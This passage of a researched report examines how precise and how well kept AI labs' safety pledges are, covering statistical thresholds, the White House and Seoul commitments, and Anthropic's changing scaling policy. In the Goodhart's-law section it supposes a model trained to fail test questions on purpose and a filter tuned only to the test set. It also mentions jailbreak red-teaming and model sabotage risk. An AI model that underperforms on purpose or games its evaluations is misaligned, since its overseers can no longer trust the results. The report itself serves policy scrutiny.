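Other results favoured AI. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A lab whose threshold was "doubles a beginner's chance of success" would not know whether these models had reached it, because the range includes both a doubling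 and no effect.

The results were also out of date when they appeared. The trial began in June 2025, and by the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of the worst case.

Labs could reduce some of this uncertainty by running more trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed one trial by Anthropic that tested with human participants whether AI helps with biological weapons, and none by six other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI had published one on GPT-4 in January 2024, so the list may have left out older studies. A lab that never runs a trial is partly responsible for the thin evidence, even if it describes that evidence truthfully.

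### What if a score lands near the mark?

Chance affects scores even on a good test. Suppose Northlake, the invented lab, sets a trigger of 50% on a test with 400 independent questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of such questions that the model would get right in the long run and *n* is the number of questions in the test. For a model near 50%, this gives √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

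A score of 49% means 196 right answers, and 51% means 204. Whether Northlake has to delay a release could depend on that eight-question difference, which could easily be due to chance. A model with a true rate of 51% would score below 50% about a third of the time. If Northlake could test that model three times with fresh questions and choose which result to report, it would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one score below the trigger.

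Northlake could add a safety margin by lowering the trigger to 45%. A model with a true rate of 50% would then score below the trigger only about one time in fifty, down from nearly half the time. The margin would also cause more false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 46% would set off the trigger about two times in three.

Northlake could also add questions to the test. Having four times as many would halve the standard error, but only if the questions were independent. If the 400 questions came in 40 groups of ten, and a model always got a whole group right or wrong, the test would be no more informative than one with 40 questions, and its standard error would be about eight points.

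Trials with people are much harder to enlarge. If the ±13 points in Anthropic's planning trial is a margin of error, cutting it to ±3 would take about 19 times as many people, or 150 to 190 in each group.

Even though AI risk is hard to measure, Northlake can still promise to add safeguards if a model scores "45% or more on the first run". Poor measurement makes the score a less reliable sign of danger, but it doesn't make it harder to check whether Northlake kept its promise.

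### Can a lab train towards the mark?

Publishing a pass mark may make a test less useful, because people who have to meet a target often find ways to improve their results without improving what the test is supposed to measure. This is known as Goodhart's law. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

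A lab could do something similar with a published test. Northlake could train its model to fail the biology questions on the test while leaving it able to answer similar ones. It could also train its filter on the 1,000 agreed harmful requests, so that the filter blocks 995 of them but misses the same requests when they are reworded. Engineers can produce the same result without intending to cheat if they keep adjusting a filter until it passes a familiar test. The risk is greatest when a commitment depends on one published test, as xAI's limit on dishonest answers does.

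Anthropic found a related problem in some computational biology tests that were meant to measure longer reasoning and the use of specialist tools. Its models could score very highly by searching the scientific literature or recalling material from their training data.

School exams offer a partial solution, because the pass mark is public but the questions stay secret until the day. A lab could publish its pass mark and the subjects covered, while an outside tester keeps the questions secret and replaces them regularly. The lab could then no longer train on the questions, but the public would have to trust the tester to choose sensible ones.

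### How often do labs give numbers?

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. No company scored above 10% for numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks succeed.

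A few frameworks give numbers for the size of the harm. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company states what probability of such harm it would accept. A framework concerned with 1,000 deaths would read the same whether the company accepted a yearly chance of one in ten or one in a million.

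In a revised edition from 2026, Stelling and colleagues estimated that a company matching the best framework on each criterion would score 54%. They assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, not the February 2026 rewrite. The scoring also involves judgement, and G42's third place needs extra caution because the researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped to write G42's framework.

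### When is a general standard better than an exact rule?

In a 1992 article, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of exact rules and general standards. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide in advance what people may do. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court decides after someone has acted. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court has to judge each case. A rule is therefore more economical when the same situation comes up often.

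Suppose, to use invented figures, that finding a sound threshold for a biology test costs $10 million, and that under a general standard with no threshold, experts spend $1 million arguing about each new model. The threshold saves money if it lasts for more than ten models. If models change so quickly that it becomes useless after three, the general standard is cheaper.

This is a good argument for some vague laws, but a weaker one for vague voluntary safety frameworks. Kaplow assumed that a court or another authority would eventually fill in the missing detail, which may never happen when labs interpret their own frameworks. Courts also often rule only after someone has been hurt, which is a poor way to determine what counts as "appropriate safeguards" against a pandemic.

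Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025, has argued against prescriptive AI laws for similar reasons. AI changes faster than legislators can revise a statute, and the government lacks much of the necessary expertise, so an early law could lock in the wrong methods. In a 2025 paper he proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify developers who choose to take part. These bodies could update their requirements more easily than a legislature could.

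Ball's position still allows for precise disclosure requirements. In 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is much more worried about catastrophe, wrote an article calling for labs to be more open about their models' capabilities and their safety plans. A law could set a firm deadline for such disclosures without telling labs how to make their models safe.

### Are labs exact where measurement is easy?

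If vagueness came only from the difficulty of measuring risk, labs would be exact about duties that need no new science, such as testing every three months or publishing a report by a certain date. The results from Stelling and colleagues allow a rough check of this. A score of 0% means a framework does not mention the subject.

| What the framework should contain | Does it need new science? | Scores of the twelve companies |
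|---|---|---|
| A numerical capability threshold | Largely | Eight scored 10% or less |
| A numerical target for safeguards against misuse | Partly | None scored above 10% |
| A testing schedule | No | Seven scored 10% or less |
| An executive in charge of risk | No | Eight scored 0% |
| Internal audits | No | Seven scored 0% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings | No | All scored 0% |
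| A procedure for deciding whether to proceed | No | Ten scored 50% or more |

Except in their decision procedures, companies did badly even where they could have been exact. The difficulty of measuring risk can't explain why a company publishes no testing schedule. A small company might leave one out for other reasons, such as not knowing when it will next train a model, and some companies may have private schedules. But a company that publishes no schedule also avoids the embarrassment of missing a test date.

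The best available practice is also stronger in some areas than in others. A company that copied the strongest framework on every point would score 75% for governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% for analysing risk and setting thresholds. The median company scored 20% and 17% respectively. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

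This reading is sensible, but the best score can also be low because no company wanted to go first. Targets for safeguards are a likely example. Companies can count how many harmful requests a filter blocks without a breakthrough in biology, yet no company in the study published a target much like Northlake's.

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, within the promised six months of the first. Anyone can check those dates, but the risk ratings in the reports are much harder to check. In the February report, Anthropic described its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report.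 It is hard to say what evidence would prove that a "low" risk was really moderate.

According to The Next Web, the August report also found that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations through its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. A company can check whether a filter is running without measuring how dangerous its model is.

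Some companies have even removed details that were easy to provide. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could help review its safety decisions. The newer version refers only to an "appropriate governance function", although naming a committee requires no progress in the science of AI risk.

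## Were the dated and numbered pledges kept?

Several of the labs' pledges did not depend on how dangerous a model was. Labs promised to publish documents by a certain date, spend a stated share of their computing power on safety research, or refuse particular kinds of work. If the main difficulty were measuring that danger, labs should have kept these pledges fairly reliably.

### The White House commitments

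In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included protecting model weights, reporting publicly on models, and red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at what all sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. The White House text included no criteria for judging whether a commitment had been kept, so the researchers turned it into 30 yes-or-no questions based on its wording. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. The team attributed many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and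 resolved the disagreements as a group.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. In the detailed results in Wang and colleagues, that average is 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the results table but a zero in the summary.

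A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, and just one of the eight commitments required public reporting. For example, a company might guard its model weights well but not publish how, to keep the details from potential thieves. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

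The table compares some of the more exact promises with some of the looser ones.

| Promise | Wording | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | Exact | 16 |
| Report what models can do | Fairly exact | 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Loose | 12 |
| Report safety evaluations | Fairly exact | 5 |
| Cover every risk on a stated list when red-teaming | Fairly exact | 2 |
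| Empower trust and safety teams | Loose | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Exact | 1 or 2, depending on Palantir |
| Help citizens understand AI | Loose | 0 |

Companies did not reliably do better on pledges with exact wording. How much a pledge demanded of a company and whether it served the company's interests seem to explain more. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, and reporting what a model can do also advertises it. Far fewer companies published safety tests, whose results can embarrass them.

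The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated. Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

Loose wording also made it easy to comply without doing much. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said this promise was so vague that a scheme excluding many problems with the models "arguably complies". He also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded issues with its models, even though the commitments specifically covered them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the same subject as of that December. OpenAI may have improved its scheme by then, or the reviewers may have read the promise differently.

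The study can't show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than fifteen months to comply. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### The Seoul deadline

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

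Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed. Several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the last few days before the deadline or as it arrived. The timing suggests that they finished because of the deadline, though they might have written frameworks eventually without it.

xAI published only a draft, on the day the summit opened. It applied to unspecified future models, and the company said it would release a revised version within three months. That second deadline passed on 10 May. The finished framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after xAI's own deadline and 191 days after the summit opened. In between, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described.

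By late 2025, METR's list showed that ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published nothing that METR counted. Of four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not.

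The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test nine days after the summit opened. It found that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully met the pledge, including Meta, which had published a framework on time. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

The two counts differ because the pledge set an exact date but was less exact about what the document had to contain. The companies had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how they would stay below them. The pledge also includes the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but reviewers can disagree about whether its thresholds are clear enough.

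The pledge set no penalty for missing the deadline. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both received bad publicity and low grades, but the index gave companies without a framework some credit for having signed safety commitments.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

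In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

OpenAI didn't say how to count the 20% it promised. According to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the last.

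Suppose Northlake, the invented lab, had 10,000 chips when it made the same promise.

| Reading | Chips used for safety | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 each year | 8,000 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 500 each year | 2,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 100 each year, then 1,700 | 2,000 chip-years |

The first reading requires four times as much as the others. Under the last reading, nobody could show that Northlake had broken its promise until the fourth year ended. By then, the promise might also take only a small share of Northlake's chips, because the 20% applies only to the chips it had at the start. If Northlake had grown to 200,000 chips, the final 1,700 would be less than 1% of them.

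About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, however the pledge was interpreted, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people that month, less than a year after announcing it. A New Yorker investigation from April 2026, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

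US senators also asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, how it would dedicate the 20% or, if it wouldn't, what percentage it was spending on safety research. OpenAI reaffirmed the promise in August 2024, NDTV reported, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

That is a much easier promise to keep. OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it can fairly argue that the computing power was never meant for Superalignment alone. But the same announcement described the new work as additional to its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts those efforts towards the 20%, it has changed what the pledge covers.

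The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it has time. The people who were supposed to use the computing power say they never received it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping the pledge without knowing how much computing power it had in July 2023 and how much it has since used for alignment.

### Google's late model card

A model card, which some labs call a system card, is the report a lab publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Under the White House commitments, Google promised these reports for all significant new public releases within the commitments' scope, with no deadline for publishing them.

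Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon let anyone use it for free. It published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller version on 28 April. Google explained that the release was "experimental" and that full documentation would come when the model became generally available.

In an August 2025 letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The Seoul text requires companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but, like the White House text, sets no deadline for each model. Google therefore had a defence, although a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model. A requirement to publish the report "on or before the day of release" would have removed that defence.

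Google suffered no formal penalty. It published the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model that November, so the criticism may have had some effect.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

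Google's pledge on weapons was fairly testable, since a contract to build a targeting system for missiles would clearly have broken it. Contracts for general services were harder to judge. Google agreed in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, and critics said the army could use it in combat. Google said the contract did not cover weapons work. The phrase "principal purpose" in the pledge helped Google's case, because most of what a cloud service does has nothing to do with weapons.

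On 4 February 2025, Google removed the promise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles call for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This wording, which replaced a ban that outsiders could check, is much closer to Northlake's "appropriate safeguards".

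Google had kept the right to amend its pledge, so it could drop the ban without breaking the pledge. With no minimum term or notice period, it could do so as soon as the ban became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

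In its charter, also from 2018, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wanted to prevent a race in which nobody had time for safety.

According to the charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI didn't say who would estimate that chance or decide which rivals were safety-conscious, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

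OpenAI may already have had occasion to use the clause. In March 2025 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded over safety concerns, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. OpenAI went on competing. It could reply that Anthropic's forecast was wrong, that powerful AI is not AGI, or that OpenAI was itself closer to building it. Any of these answers is enough, because OpenAI decides whether the clause applies.

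The charter was still on OpenAI's website in early 2026, but OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause.

### Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits

Anthropic kept a pledge in February 2026 even though doing so hurt the company considerably, the same month it dropped its promise to pause. Its 2025 contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

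Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors as well as its own contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's separate designation while it considered the case. After these early rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but could not get Pentagon contracts while the litigation continued.

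Given the numbers used earlier for Northlake, a lab that cared only about money might have given in. Anthropic's managers may have cared about the two limits for their own sake. They also had commercial reasons to hold firm, since everyone would have noticed a retreat in such a public dispute. Customers also rewarded the refusal, and Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend.

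The limits were clear but narrow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later faced questions about the company's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children at a school. According to the Future of Life Institute, he admitted he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise about autonomous weapons even if its model had helped to choose the target. If Amodei didn't know how the military had used the model, Anthropic would also have had trouble detecting a breach by its customer.

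### The trend by mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' safety practices more broadly. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weigh as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

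The earlier scores come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the winter edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 |

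Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in 2026, and only Meta improved. The top three companies' scores fell only slightly, and changes in the method could easily explain those declines. The institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. The scores for xAI and DeepSeek fell much more.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers credited its detailed definitions and outside reviews, so a company can improve its grade while weakening its central promise.

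Since then the leaders of several labs have said they would support a pause if their competitors stopped too. Those statements leave out what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern, so it isn't a neutral observer. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That complaint may be fair for some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral missed the Seoul deadline.

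### Pledges and outcomes

| Pledge | Test | Outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 30 yes-or-no questions about public conduct | Average score of 52% | Published scores; no penalty |
| Safety framework by the Paris summit, 2024 | Did the company publish one by 10 February 2025? | Ten of sixteen had published by late 2025, with xAI's final version six months late | Low grades from watchdogs |
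| OpenAI's 20% of computing power, 2023 | Share of July 2023 computing power spent on alignment by July 2027 | Far below 20% when the team closed, according to insiders | Resignations, bad press and questions from senators |
| Google's reports on new models, 2023 | Did a report accompany Gemini 2.5 Pro? | First report came 22 days after release | Letter from sixty parliamentarians |
| Google's ban on weapons work, 2018 | Did Google build technology mainly meant to injure people? | Disputed while in force; withdrawn in February 2025 | Criticism; no penalty |
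| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, 2018 | Did OpenAI stop competing when a careful rival came close to AGI? | Never invoked; OpenAI judges the trigger | None |
| Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Did Anthropic agree to remove them? | Kept | Lost Pentagon work and a legal fight, but more public support |

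## What did Anthropic do when its own thresholds came near?

Anthropic was the first lab to publish an if-then policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its models have since come close to several of the policy's thresholds. The policy's history is therefore the longest record of how a lab behaves as its models approach a threshold. The table of its nine versions draws on the changelog Anthropic attaches to the policy.

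| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, with a promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Case-by-case arguments replace tests fixed in advance; longer gap between tests; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security rules cover fewer kinds of insider |
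| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the unilateral duty to pause; adds risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI-research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
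| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewrites the AI-research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

### The promises of 2023

In the first version, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of capabilities with required safeguards. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited extent.

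Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for the level it had reached. It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on for each later level. The pause depended on these definitions, because a lab can't pause over a missing safeguard until someone has specified that safeguard.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and disclosed four lapses:

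- It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy that named them.
- Some of its tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- In one domain, its staff had not designed the tests to show the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it loosened the policy. It dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also extended the limit between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter limit had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. That is a reasonable argument for a longer interval, but a company that tests three days late could also keep the limit and schedule its tests earlier.

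On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise would have come due 52 days later, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections. By then the policy named some capabilities that would require more than ASL-3, but it didn't specify the ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic later abandoned the approach altogether because it found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

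### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The company could no longer rule out that the model crossed its threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established that the model did. It added filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and tightened security around the model weights. Seven months earlier, it had published a non-binding outline of these measures.

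This is the clearest case of the policy working as intended. A possible danger appeared, and Anthropic had the main safeguards ready on the day of release. The Next Web reported a gap in them: the filters did not run on some contractors' conversations until April 2026. But a policy that required proof of danger would have let Anthropic release the model without any of these safeguards.

Anthropic had also changed the security requirement eight days before the release. ASL-3 security has to stop a range of attackers from stealing the model weights. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that range, meaning very capable employees working for, or under pressure from, a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

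Anthropic argued that these people mattered little to the biological threat it had in mind, which involves large numbers of people using an unprotected model. That is more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft, and few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

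Anthropic's argument about the threat may be right, but it would have been equally valid six months earlier, when nobody could have suspected the company of changing the rule to match its defences. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic could have met the old requirement on 22 May. Under the six-month notice rule invented for Northlake, it would have had to meet that requirement or hold back Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's current policy lets the board approve a change and publish it on the day it takes effect.

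### What did version 3.0 change?

A different threshold in the policy required extra work once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

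Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with one that has no threshold for entry-level research. The old policy required the company to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new one, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

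Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
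- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

The earlier policy required Anthropic to have its safeguards ready, though a clause added in October 2024 let it lower them if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 reverses this default by requiring a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals, which it admits it will often lack. It has no duty to delay if several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is roughly the situation the company describes.

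Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a lab that pauses alone would let less careful rivals set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The old escape clause already covered part of the problem, although it might not have helped Anthropic if it reached a threshold well ahead of anyone else.

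Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promise. On the published record, Anthropic never found that a model required a pause and then refused to pause. It changed the rule first, which the policy allowed. The charge is stronger as a criticism of the impression Anthropic gave, because people who had relied on the promise lost it before it was tested.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy weakened the duty to stop but gave outsiders much more to read about the risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and saw nothing in it likely to bind Anthropic in any important way. He thought the parts that mattered most were the risk reports, the roadmap and the need for several people or bodies to approve big advances in capability. He was sceptical of the risk reports at first, but changed his mind after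 reading the August 2026 edition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

### Did Anthropic meet its new goals?

The Frontier Safety Roadmap has dates, which makes it easier to check than most of the policy. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of every goal the company has finished or changed, so readers can compare it with the result. In the table, "moonshot" projects are attempts at unusually strong security, and Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave.

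| Goal | Original date | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention and safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March | Completed |
| Choose and begin one to three moonshot projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April | Completed |
| Set a new goal on data retention, or announce that there won't be one | Six weeks after the report | Announced on 5 May that there would be no new goal | Completed |
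| Prepare an inventory and cost estimate for extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security | Postponed and narrowed |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July | Completed |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built and running on live systems | Completed |
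| Train and test Claude in line with its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Update rule reworded in July; goal withdrawn on 19 October | Narrowed, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than all outside bounty hunters combined | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 | Completed early |

Anthropic met the red-teaming goal 87 days ahead of schedule. Between April and September 2026, the company paid outsiders to break the filters that block help with biological weapons. It then gave the same eight questions to an automated system, against three generations of the filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

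That is strong evidence on the question Anthropic tested, but the original goal covered filters against both chemical and biological weapons, and the published comparison mentions only the biological ones. Anthropic also wrote the goal, ran the contest and judged the result. It plans to publish more details.

Anthropic did less well on its alignment goal. It had said it would regularly check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, test its models' behaviour systematically, and thoroughly challenge its own arguments that the models were safe. It did the behavioural testing, which included examining the models' internals. But it challenged its arguments less extensively than it had intended, and it stopped routine checks of the training data because they had found nothing that its existing reviews missed.

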